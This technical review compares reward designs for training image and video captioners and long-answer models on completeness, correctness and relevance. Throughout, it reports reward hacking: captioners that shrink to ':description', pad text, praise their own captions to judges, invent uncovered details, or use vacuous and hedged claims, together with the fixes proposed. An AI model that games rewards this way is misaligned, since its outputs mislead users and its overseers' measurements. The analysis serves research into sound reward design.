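One question per image is enough to get most of the improvement. In a test with 20,000 images, it raised the average score from 40.6 to 48.0, while two or three questions raised it to 48.5. One question covers very little of an image, but the captioner can't predict which detail it will concern, so its best strategy is to describe everything that might come up.

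### Results and resistance to reward hacking

The main test used Prism, an evaluation method in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from captions. Across eleven benchmarks, the captioner's average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model about 24 times its size. The largest gain was on infographics, from 40.2 to 64.8. Scores rose from 65.6 to 80.5 on charts and from 64.1 to 70.6 on SEED, a more general image benchmark. Infographics and charts contain a lot of text and numbers, and a caption that copies them out contains the answers to many questions.

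Prism closely resembles the reward, and versions of the same small language model answered the questions in both. In a more independent test, Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in two existing image-caption collections with CapRL's and trained other vision-language models on them. The models' average score over twelve benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 58.7 with one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other.

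The reward was meant to be harder to exploit than a judge model's opinion of a caption. To compare the two kinds of reward, Xing and colleagues trained the same captioner with each of two judge models. UnifiedReward, which was trained on many short captions, gave shorter captions higher scores, and the captions shrank during training until the captioner wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave longer captions higher scores, and the captioner added irrelevant padding and repeatedly claimed that its caption was of high quality. The Prism average was 38.4 with UnifiedReward, lower than before training, and 42.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

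Neither trick works with multiple-choice questions. Praise for a caption gives the text-only model no information about the colour of a frisbee, and with an empty caption the model has to guess.

Length is still a problem, because a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to any given question. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and found that captions kept growing during training, until over 30 per cent hit the maximum length and were cut off. It added a reward term that gives full credit up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. This limits caption length but still allows well over a thousand words.

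### Inventions outside the questions

The embellished caption of the cat scores 0.85, the same as the detailed one, because the invented phone changes none of the five answers. Adding more questions would not reliably fix this. A model with access to the image generates the questions, so they mostly concern things in the image and are unlikely to mention a phone that isn't there.

Guessing can pay even when a question does cover the detail. If the caption leaves the detail out, the text-only model has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right option. If the caption states the detail and has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance becomes about $p$, assuming that a wrong detail leads to a wrong option. When a random question has a probability $s$ of asking about the detail, mentioning it changes the expected reward by

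$$s\left(p - \tfrac{1}{4}\right).$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one quarter, so a captioner can gain by stating a colour that is probably wrong. If no question covers the detail, $s$ is zero and even a certain falsehood goes unpenalised. The reward therefore behaves much like recall, with a mild penalty for the least likely guesses.

One partial remedy is to add an option for missing information. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) tests captions of video with sound using fill-in-the-blank questions in which each blank has a "Not Given" choice, so the test can distinguish a wrong detail from a missing one. It still cannot reliably catch content unrelated to the recording, because a detail missing from the reference may be true.

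Tang and colleagues found that in a training run with a question-answering reward, correctness dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to hallucinated details that the questions did not cover.

Tests of finished captioners give a more mixed picture. The first two rows below are for captioners built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the others are for a video captioner built on Qwen3-VL-4B. Each cell gives the score before and after training with question-answering rewards:

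| Test | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| HAT images, Yang and colleagues | 79.3 → 80.5 | 59.3 → 73.7 |
| Benchmark images, Tang and colleagues | 67.8 → 66.9 | 45.8 → 51.1 |
| Dream-1K videos, Yang and colleagues | 89.4 → 82.3 | 33.4 → 45.4 |
| CaReBench videos, actions, Yang and colleagues | 81.5 → 70.5 | 23.9 → 40.6 |
| CaReBench videos, objects, Yang and colleagues | 80.3 → 70.6 | 29.9 → 54.8 |

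Completeness rose everywhere. For images, correctness rose slightly in one test and fell slightly in the other, where it was lower on seven of nine benchmarks. For video, correctness fell by 7 to 11 points. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to true details that the references omit, and acknowledge that longer captions also bring occasional hallucinations. Omissions in the references explain less of the drop on Dream-1K, because the scoring there used denser references and was lenient towards plausible details that the original references lacked.

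The number of errors can also grow while the error rate stays stable. Ye and colleagues tested the released CapRL model and found that its captions were about three times as long as those of its starting model. If the number of claims grew in proportion, the HAT percentages would mean that a caption with 4 false claims out of 20 now had about 12 out of 60, even though correctness had gone up.

Some of these falsehoods are specific. Ye and colleagues show a photograph of a carved pumpkin at night. CapRL's caption mentions a small piece of paper or cardboard with the number "4" on it, possibly part of a shopping basket, but the human reference mentions neither object. In another photograph, a stone hand reaches towards a bird on a statue's head, but CapRL's caption describes a gloved hand that probably belongs to a gardener.

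The released model's score rose from 70.0 to 82.6 on CaptionQA, which tests how useful a caption is for answering questions. But on CapArena, where a judge model compares captions with those of other captioners, its score fell from −34.0 to −50.6. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive length and poorer fluency. Tang and colleagues got the opposite result on CapArena with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, where CapRL scored 17.6 and its starting model −6.9. So it is unclear from CapArena whether the longer captions are better overall.

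### Adding a check against the image

The obvious fix is to add a reward term that depends on whether the caption's statements are true. *VCGD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a captioner that receives a question and writes a numbered list of visual clues. The reward is an unweighted sum of four terms: whether GPT-4 can answer the question from the clues alone, the share of key points the clues contain, how well the clues match the image according to a version of CLIP, and whether the format is correct. The image term is averaged over the clues, so one invented clue in a long list barely lowers it, while a correct answer adds a full point. The key-point term is meant to discourage redundancy, but it measures recall and so doesn't penalize irrelevant clues.

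*CCCaption*, by Tang and colleagues, checks the caption claim by claim. It approximates recall by using a set of questions in place of a full list of the facts in the image, and precision by using a set of short claims in place of a full list of the facts the caption states.

**Questions from several models.** CapRL's questions all came from one model, and anything that model tends to overlook never becomes a question. Tang and colleagues used four: LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and two versions of Qwen. A program picks one of them at random to write a question and keeps the question if it is valid and related to the image. Once there are enough questions, the program calculates how varied they are:

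$$V = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(s_{ij} - \bar{s}\big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of questions, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of questions $i$ and $j$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. If $V$ is below 0.1, the program removes the question that contributes least to it and tries another. The final set covers 44,000 images, with about ten questions each.

The formula is a strange measure of variety because it depends on how much the similarities differ from one another rather than how low they are. Four unrelated questions, with every similarity at 0, fail with a $V$ of 0, while two pairs of duplicates pass with a $V$ of 0.22 because their similarities are 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs.

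The questions nevertheless worked better than those from a single model. With Qwen3-VL-2B as the captioner, the average score over four benchmarks was 43.3 before training, 44.1 after training on questions written with CapRL's method, and 45.9 after training on the new set. The gain may come more from using several models than from the formula.

**Claims checked against the image.** For the second reward, the method splits each caption into at most five short claims. A judge model scores each claim separately from 0 to 1 for how well the image supports it, and the reward is the average score. If the embellished caption produces five claims and the judge gives the claim about the phone a 0 and the others a 1, the reward is 0.8. This reward can penalize errors that the questions miss because it checks claims even when no question covers them.

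However, it only partly closes the gap. A caption of several hundred words contains far more than five basic facts, so either some facts go unchecked or a claim has to combine several. The judge is also Qwen3-VL-2B, the model the captioner started from, so it may accept some of the captioner's mistakes. Checking one short claim is easier than writing a whole caption, which is the main reason to expect the judge to catch errors the captioner makes.

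**The weighted sum.** The full reward is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{comp}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{corr}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. Completeness therefore gets only 5 per cent of the weight. Tang and colleagues give the sparsity of hallucinations as the reason. If most claims are true, the captions for an image have similar correctness scores, and a rare false claim needs a large weight to stand out. With five questions and five claims, one more correct answer adds 0.01 to the reward, while one fully rejected claim takes off 0.19.

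GRPO scales each reward by the spread of rewards among captions of the same image, so completeness can still determine which caption is favored when several are about equally correct, even though this looks like a reward for correctness alone.

A question gives GRPO no training signal if every caption answers it or none does, because it then adds the same amount to every reward. Tang and colleagues therefore change how often they use each question during training. They sample five captions per image and compute the variance of the results for each question, which is 0 if all five captions answer it correctly and 0.24 if three do. After each pass through the data, they add this variance to the question's sampling weight and rescale the weights, so questions on which captions differ come up more often.

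### What each reward contributes

The finished captioner, CCCaption-2B, improved mostly in completeness, even though correctness had 95 per cent of the weight. Its Prism average over nine benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 52.8, slightly above Qwen3-VL-32B's 52.3. Its average correctness score rose only from 70.2 to 70.6.

Tang and colleagues also compare CCCaption with CapRL, which scored 51.1 for completeness and 66.9 for correctness. But CapRL started from an older and weaker model, so the changes during training are more informative than the final scores. CapRL gained 5.3 points in completeness and lost 0.9 in correctness, while CCCaption gained 2.8 and 0.4. CCCaption's second reward seems to have prevented the loss of correctness, and perhaps made the gain in completeness smaller, though the different starting models make even this comparison uncertain.

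A cleaner comparison comes from training Qwen3-VL-2B with parts of the method removed. ChartQA consists of questions about charts, and OCRBench tests the reading of text in images:

| Training | ChartQA completeness | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench completeness | OCRBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness reward only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
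| Correctness reward only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both, without adaptive question sampling | 73.92 | 66.33 | 52.43 | 83.92 |
| Both, full method | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

The clearest result is that completeness on OCRBench fell by almost 10 points when training rewarded only correctness. This is the familiar failure of a precision reward, since a captioner can avoid misreading a sign by not reporting what it says. On ChartQA, however, completeness rose slightly.

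The results of training with the completeness reward alone fit the theory less well. On ChartQA, correctness rose by 1.3 points instead of falling. On OCRBench, correctness fell by only 0.4 points, and completeness fell by 2.3 even though the reward measures it. This may be because the training questions were about text less often than OCRBench's are, so the captioner learned to describe other details.

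Using both rewards gave the highest completeness on both benchmarks. On OCRBench, completeness was 7.4 points higher than with the completeness reward alone. The two goals can support each other because a misread word is a false claim and also leads the text-only model to a wrong answer. But some conflict remained, since using both rewards gave lower correctness than the correctness reward alone, by 1.4 points on ChartQA and 0.5 on OCRBench.

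Adaptive question sampling raised completeness by 1.2 and 2.9 points on the two benchmarks. It raised correctness by 0.4 points on one and lowered it by 0.8 on the other. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs, as could the 0.4-point fall in correctness on OCRBench that Tang and colleagues cite as evidence that the completeness reward alone causes hallucination.

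## Comparing captions with references claim by claim

CCCaption checks a caption's claims against the image but still measures completeness with questions. A detailed reference caption can replace the questions. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model splits the generated caption and the reference into claims.
2. A vision-language model checks each of the caption's claims against the image. The share it accepts is the precision.
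3. A language model checks which of the reference's claims the caption covers. That share is the recall.

The object-level F1 that Nguyen and colleagues used is similar but covers only a fixed list of objects, while claims can also describe colours, positions, actions and written text.

Suppose the reference for the cat photograph is "A grey cat asleep on a table next to a laptop and a cup". It makes six claims: there is a cat, it is grey, it is asleep, it is on a table, a laptop is next to it, and a cup is next to it. The policy writes "A grey cat on a table next to a laptop and a phone, in front of a window", which also makes six:

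| Claim | True of the image? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | Yes | Yes |
| The cat is grey | Yes | Yes |
| The cat is on a table | Yes | Yes |
| A laptop is next to the cat | Yes | Yes |
| A phone is next to the cat | No | No |
| A window is behind the cat | Yes | No |

Five of the caption's six claims are true, so precision is 0.83. The caption covers four of the reference's six claims, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.74.

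Unlike MOCHa's text-only reward, the check against the image can distinguish the phone, which isn't in the image, from the window, which is in the image but not in the reference. The designer still has to decide whether to reward mentioning the window, and whether to penalize the phone more than the missing cup.

### Rewarding the number of claims

*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores captions without references. Its method, FEEDQUILL, samples several captions for an image and splits them into claims. Several vision-language models then answer "yes" or "no" to whether each claim is correct. The share of correct claims, $c_p$, measures fidelity, and the total number of claims, $c_r$, measures descriptiveness.

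FEEDQUILL does not use these numbers directly as rewards. It pairs up captions of the same image and trains one reward model to predict which has the higher $c_p$, and another to predict which has the higher $c_r$. PPO then maximises the sum of the two models' scores,

$$r = c_p + 0.5\,c_r,$$

with a KL penalty. Checking claims is slow, but a trained reward model can score a new caption in one step.

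The invented phone counts towards $c_r$ just as the window does, so only $c_p$ discourages it. An experiment with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 shows how much each part depends on the other. The scores are DCScores, which combine precision and recall:

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of correct claims only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of claims only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
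| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding only the number of claims greatly lowered the score, as expected, since false claims were rewarded too. Rewarding only precision barely improved it, perhaps because the captioner dropped true claims along with false ones. Adding the claim-count reward to the precision reward raised the score by 9.3 points for the smaller model and 11.5 for the larger.

RLAIF-V, an earlier method that counts only incorrect statements, reduced the share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions from 25.3 to 4.3 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent FEEDQUILL achieved. But RLAIF-V's DCScore was only 28.2.

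FEEDQUILL raised the DCScore of the stronger LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 43.5 to 55.7, above GPT-4o's 53.4. But GPT-4o scored only 45.8 in the BalCapRL tests, so DCScores from different papers are not comparable. *A Glance Is All You Need* later rebuilt FEEDQUILL as a baseline with F1 over claims as its reward, so that false claims no longer directly earned reward.

### True details that the reference omits

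DCScore, which Ye, Zeng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives full credit for true details that the reference omits. If the reference makes $|O|$ claims, and the caption matches $q$ of them and adds $u$ other true claims, recall is

$$\frac{q + u}{|O| + u}.$$

In the example, crediting the window raises recall from 4/6 to 5/7. Ye, Zeng and colleagues compared the measure with expert ratings of 500 captions. The correlation was 0.66 with such credit and 0.62 without it, so the experts seem to have valued some of what the references left out.

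If the formula is used as a reward, a model can raise its score by adding other true claims instead of the missing ones. In the example, 20 extra true claims would raise recall to 24/26, or 0.92, even though the caption still wouldn't mention the cup or that the cat is asleep.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, closed most of this loophole. Their reward, CuRe, gives a true claim half credit if the reference omits it, and limits how many such claims can count towards recall. For a caption with $n$ claims,

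$$p = \frac{q + 0.5\,u}{n} \qquad r = \frac{q + 0.5\,\min(u,\,|O| - q)}{|O| + 0.5\,\min(u,\,|O| - q)} \qquad R = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,r.$$

The limit is the number of reference claims that the caption misses. The caption in the example misses two, so 20 extra claims could raise recall only to 5/7. Gao and colleagues found that without the limit, the captioner could inflate recall with correct but redundant details. An empty caption gets a precision of zero, so it earns no reward.

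Small changes to the cat caption show how differently CuRe and plain F1 behave:

| Caption | F1 | CuRe |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Without the phone | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| With "asleep" added | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Without the window | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Fixing the omission raises F1 more than removing the invention does, but removing the invention raises CuRe more, because precision has 70 per cent of the weight. In the last row, CuRe gives the caption a *higher* score if it leaves out the window, even though the window is really there. Half credit lowers any precision above one half, and the small gain in recall does not make up for it. Half credit is therefore usually a mild penalty for a fairly accurate captioner.

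These figures weight all claims equally. The full reward sorts claims into ten categories, scores each separately and takes a weighted average, with the most weight on actions (1.8) and the least on categories such as lighting and camera work (0.8). The average ignores how many claims each category contains. If a caption makes ten correct claims about objects, all in the reference, and one false claim about the lighting, its precision is 0.6 rather than 10/11. A captioner could therefore raise its precision a lot by avoiding a category where it is unreliable, though it would lose recall if the reference covers that category.

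Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B to imitate about 78,000 video captions written by Gemini 3.0 Pro, then applied GRPO with different rewards on 8,000 other videos. DREAM-1K compares the events in a caption with those in a reference, and VCapsBench measures how many questions about the video a caption covers:

| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
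| Imitation only | 31.4 | 38.8 | 77.5 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 77.8 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 78.5 |
| Full CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 78.6 |

Full CuRe produced a large gain in precision, a modest loss of recall on one benchmark and a small gain in coverage on the other. The loss of recall is consistent with the reward weights. It is harder to explain why the full reward gave higher precision than the precision reward alone. Each result comes from a single training run, but five points is a large difference to arise by chance.

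### References as random samples

A reward can also encourage true details that are missing from the reference even if it ignores them, as long as the captioner can't predict what the reference will mention. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward on this idea. A judge model compares the generated caption with a reference, looking for contradictions and for facts that only the reference mentions, and checks the image to decide whether the caption is at fault. It then scores the caption from 0 to 10 on correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward combines the three scores using fixed weights.

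Lu and colleagues call the reward "hypergeometric". The hypergeometric distribution describes draws without replacement, such as the number of winning tickets in a handful drawn from a bag. It is part of an idealised analysis of what the judge's marks encourage, and is never computed during training.

Suppose an image contains $N$ facts and the reference mentions $m$ of them, chosen at random. The caption states $c$ correct facts and $e$ false ones. The chance that it covers everything in the reference is

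$$P_{\text{comp}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i},$$

and the chance that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference is

$$P_{\text{corr}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

Suppose there are ten facts and the reference mentions three of them at random. A caption with eight correct facts includes all three with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 0.47, and a caption with nine does so with probability 0.70. Similarly, a single error goes unnoticed with probability 0.70, and two errors with probability 0.47. The best strategy is to state all ten facts and invent nothing, whatever the size of the reference, although a short reference weakens the incentive. Lu and colleagues use this argument to explain why a captioner can become better than the references used to train it.

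The argument assumes that references sample the facts at random, but real references don't. Captioners mention a cat far more often than the window behind it, and a caption earns no reward for a fact that no reference mentions. The analysis also assumes that the judge notices an error only where the reference covers the same fact. The invented phone contradicts nothing in the example reference, so the judge would not penalize it, and MOCHa mostly wouldn't either.

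In practice the reward worked well. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO, then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. Precision and recall come from DeCapBench, the benchmark for DCScore, and factuality comes from another caption benchmark, CapMAS:

| Training | Precision | Recall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.7 | 55.6 | 76.3 |
| Full reward | 87.8 | 58.8 | 81.5 |
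| No correctness mark | 87.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 |
| No completeness mark | 87.9 | 55.3 | 81.0 |
| Judge does not see the reference | 85.8 | 53.2 | 76.3 |
| Judge does not see the image | 86.9 | 56.5 | 81.4 |

The gain in recall disappeared without the completeness mark. Removing the correctness mark eliminated the gain in factuality but hardly changed precision on the other benchmark. Hiding the reference from the judge worsened results more than hiding the image did, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reference.

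Lu and colleagues then used the trained captioner to write new references and retrained the original model with them. Recall rose to 60.9, while precision fell to 86.4.

Human annotators also checked the captions of 500 images. They confirmed 4,137 omissions and 494 errors in captions from the retrained model, VCap, against 7,997 and 996 for GPT-5.4. Seed 2.0 Pro had 4,289 omissions and 442 errors. VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words and Seed's 497, so VCap used three times as many words to omit 4 per cent fewer facts, and made 12 per cent more errors. The test also favours long captions, because each model's caption served as a reference for the others, and a longer caption contains more facts that the others can omit.

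### The price of an error

*ClaimDiff-RL* scores only the places where the caption and the reference differ. A judge model lists these differences, checks each against the image, and records which caption is at fault and how serious the fault is. Errors in the three levels of severity have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If there are $D$ differences, and the weighted errors add up to $E_A$ for the generated caption and $E_B$ for the reference, the method offers two rewards:

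$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2 \times 1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}.$$

The relative reward is above one half when the generated caption has less serious errors than the reference. The actor-only reward ignores the reference's errors. ("Actor" is another word for the policy.)

Compared with its reference, the cat caption omits the cup and the fact that the cat is asleep, invents the phone, and adds the window. Suppose the judge gives the phone a weight of 1.6 and each omission a weight of 1. Then $E_A$ is 3.6, and $E_B$ is 1 because the reference omits the window. The relative reward is 0.30 and the actor-only reward is 0.44.

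Without the window, the two rewards would be 0.13 and 0.25. Both versions therefore reward true additions. The relative reward does so partly by counting the omission against the reference, while the actor-only reward counts the window as one more difference on which the caption contains no error.

The severity weights control the balance between errors and omissions. The experiments used Qwen3-VL-32B, after training on two million captions by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The same Gemini model wrote the references and acted as judge. With the relative reward, the average numbers of hallucinations and missing facts per caption on 160 images were:

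| Severity weights | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Each increase in the penalties removed more hallucinations than it added omissions, but the second increase removed fewer hallucinations per added omission. The first removed 0.58 hallucinations and added 0.27 omissions, and the second removed 0.28 and added 0.16.

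Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, wrote separate scoring criteria for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treats a detail as reliable if at least three of them mention it. It then compares these details with a caption from the model in training and writes a pass-or-fail criterion for each shortcoming. The weight $w_m$ of a criterion is 3 for a critical failure, such as a hallucination or the wrong main subject, 2 for an important gap and 1 for a minor flaw. If $\hat y_m$ is 1 when a caption passes criterion $m$ and 0 when it fails, the reward is

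$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\hat y_m}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

For the cat caption, the criteria might be that a caption must not mention a phone (3 points), must say the cat is asleep (2) and must mention the cup (2). A caption that leaves out the phone but still lacks the other two details would score 3/7, and one that includes both missing details but keeps the phone would score 4/7.

Claims that no criterion covers don't affect the score. Mentioning the window earns nothing, and if the next caption replaces the phone with an invented lamp, it still passes the criterion about the phone. The judge that applies the criteria during training, Qwen2.5-7B, is a text-only model, so it cannot check the lamp against the image. RubiCap is therefore good at correcting known mistakes but does little to prevent new ones.

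Huang and colleagues report that training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's win rate against its untrained self by 20.8 percentage points with one set of images and 14.4 with another. The BalCapRL group later tested the released models and found that the 7B version had gained 4.5 points on DCScore, but the 3B version had lost 0.3.

### Trivial and hedged claims

Safe but useless claims can also raise claim-level precision. If the cat caption adds five remarks such as "the composition feels balanced", and the judge accepts them all, its precision rises from 5/6 to 10/11. FEEDQUILL would reward the remarks both for raising precision and for increasing the number of claims.

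In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour during training and added a rule against it. A claim counts as correct only if it is true and a person could point to its subject in the image. "A red door" passes, while "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" fail. Under this rule, the five remarks would lower the cat caption's precision to 5/11.

BalCapRL computes precision and recall directly from a judge's verdicts on each claim, without training separate reward models. It adds a third score for clear and fluent language. To compare the parts, Ye, Saveris and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with one part removed at a time. CaptionQA again measures usefulness for answering questions, and CapArena compares whole captions:

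| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| No precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Removing the pointing rule did more harm than removing the precision score altogether, because without the rule the score accepts empty remarks and the captioner learns to produce them. Given a photograph of three stone blocks, the captioner trained without the rule wrote at length about balance, harmony and "the enduring beauty of nature", while the one trained with it described each block's shape, cracks and position.

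Removing recall may have a surprisingly small effect because BalCapRL sets the language score to zero unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference, which prevents very short captions even without recall. When Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed this condition, the average length fell to 81 and the DCScore to 39.0, below the starting model.

Removing the language score raised both DCScore and CaptionQA, but the captions became nearly twice as long and did much worse in whole-caption comparisons. Claim-level scores don't measure whether a caption is tedious to read.

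The pointing rule also rejects some useful statements. The training prompt lists "happy" and "family" as failures, though a reader may well want to know that a picture shows a happy family. Ye, Saveris and colleagues loosened the rule for evaluation to allow inferences from visible evidence, such as calling someone a bride because of her dress, veil and bouquet.

Hedging is another way to avoid being wrong. A captioner that can't tell whether an object is a phone or a tablet can write "a phone or a tablet". A lenient judge will accept the claim if the object is either one, and may also count it as covering a reference that mentions a tablet. The policy gains precision and recall without identifying the object.

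*ClaimDiff-RL* tells its judge to treat hedging as an error when the image is clear, and to do the same with repetition. It also searches the caption for phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B", and multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big),$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of such phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance is necessary because some images really are unclear, and counting phrases cannot separate honest uncertainty from evasion.

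A related loophole is to write a caption so vague that the judge finds nothing to compare. Such a caption would get full marks if the absence of differences counted as the absence of errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* instead gives a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences, but this means that a caption that matches its reference perfectly also gets only a neutral reward.

CuRe relies on a penalty for excess claims, which starts when a caption makes more than 1.5 times as many claims as its reference and rises gradually to a maximum of 0.2 at 2.5 times as many. VCap's text-quality mark discourages remarks that praise the caption's completeness, but it has a weight of only 0.01.

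### Claim-level scores against a single grade

Comparing captions claim by claim takes a lot of compute. CuRe needed about 2,000 GPU-hours for 8,000 videos, largely because a model with 235 billion parameters splits, checks and matches the claims. Asking a judge for one overall grade instead takes less compute.

Two groups trained the same captioner both ways. The *ClaimDiff-RL* figures are for its relative reward and for an overall grade from a judge that sees the same kind of reference. CAPability tests nine aspects of captions, such as colour and counting:

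| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Overall grade | Claim-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K F1, CuRe | 34.7 | 37.4 | 41.4 |
| VCapsBench accuracy, CuRe | 64.5 | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| CAPability F1, *ClaimDiff-RL* | 69.5 | 67.9 | 71.5 |
| Five visual question tests, *ClaimDiff-RL* | 58.2 | 61.3 | 63.5 |

The advantage was between 2 and 4 points. It was largest for counting objects, where *ClaimDiff-RL* scored 49.8 and training on overall grades scored 37.0, below the 44.1 from before reinforcement learning. With overall grades, captions became much shorter and omitted more, so the policy had learned to avoid errors by saying less. The judge could not show with a single number that it was penalising failures on one goal and neglecting the other.

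With a weaker judge, training can fail completely. Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to grade captions from 0 to 10 against a reference. Their 3B captioner learned to praise its own captions instead of describing the image, and won only 7.8 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model.

But splitting a caption into claims is not enough by itself. Gao and colleagues tested a basic version of CuRe, with ordinary precision and recall and no half credit. Its F1 on DREAM-1K was 38.8, only 1.4 points higher than with the overall grade. On VCapsBench it was no more accurate than the overall grade, at 65.1 per cent, and more of its answers were inconsistent with the video (16.6 against 15.7 per cent). Most of CuRe's advantage therefore came from how it weighs claims and limits extras, rather than from counting claims. The actor-only version of *ClaimDiff-RL* also did slightly worse than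 the overall grade on the visual question tests, at 60.7 against 61.3.

Part of the benefit comes from having a reference at all. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested its judge on the same captions with and without human references. The judge found 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption with references, but only 0.97 and 0.44 without them. So when it had no second description to compare, the judge missed about a third of the hallucinations and nearly half of the omissions it could find with one.

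## Long answers with no source text to check against

When someone asks a language model "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model writes several paragraphs from memory, with no photograph, article or reference answer to check them against. A scorer has to search for evidence for each claim, which makes precision slow and expensive to measure. The scorer also needs a substitute for recall, because nobody can list all the facts that a complete answer should contain.

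Answering from memory also makes a third goal, relevance, much more important. A model with little information about Wildes can still fill a page with true statements about something else.

### Checking claims by search

VeriScore, a checking method from 2024, is the most common tool for this. It works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that evidence could confirm.
2. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim.
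3. A language model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

A true claim counts as false if the search finds nothing to support it, and this happens fairly often. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. Using VeriScore as a reward would therefore discourage some true claims, probably obscure ones most of all.

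The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training that needs thousands of scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds by processing all the sentences, searches and claims in parallel. They still needed 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

As a substitute for recall, VeriScore divides the number of supported claims by a constant $K$, the median number of claims in answers to that set of questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues object that $K$ is fairly arbitrary and that the ratio can exceed 1. Later versions cap the ratio at 1, but $K$ still depends on which models supplied the answers used to set it. Amatya and colleagues found that changing these models could shift the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead extracts a list of facts from documents retrieved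 for the question and measures how many the answer covers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the simplest option and counted supported claims.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J.$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third term, meant to protect relevance and general quality, $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

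Suppose a short answer makes four claims, all supported, and a long one makes 40, of which 30 have support. With $\mu = 0.1$, the rewards are:

| $\lambda$ | Short answer | Long answer | Long answer, if the judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

At the two lower values of $\lambda$, the long answer wins only if the judge prefers it. At 0.1, it wins either way.

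The added 1 does more than prevent division by zero. As Amatya and colleagues point out, it makes the first term favour longer answers when precision is equal. A single correct claim scores only 0.5, while 50 correct claims score 0.98. Adding a claim with a chance $p$ of having support raises the expected first term whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

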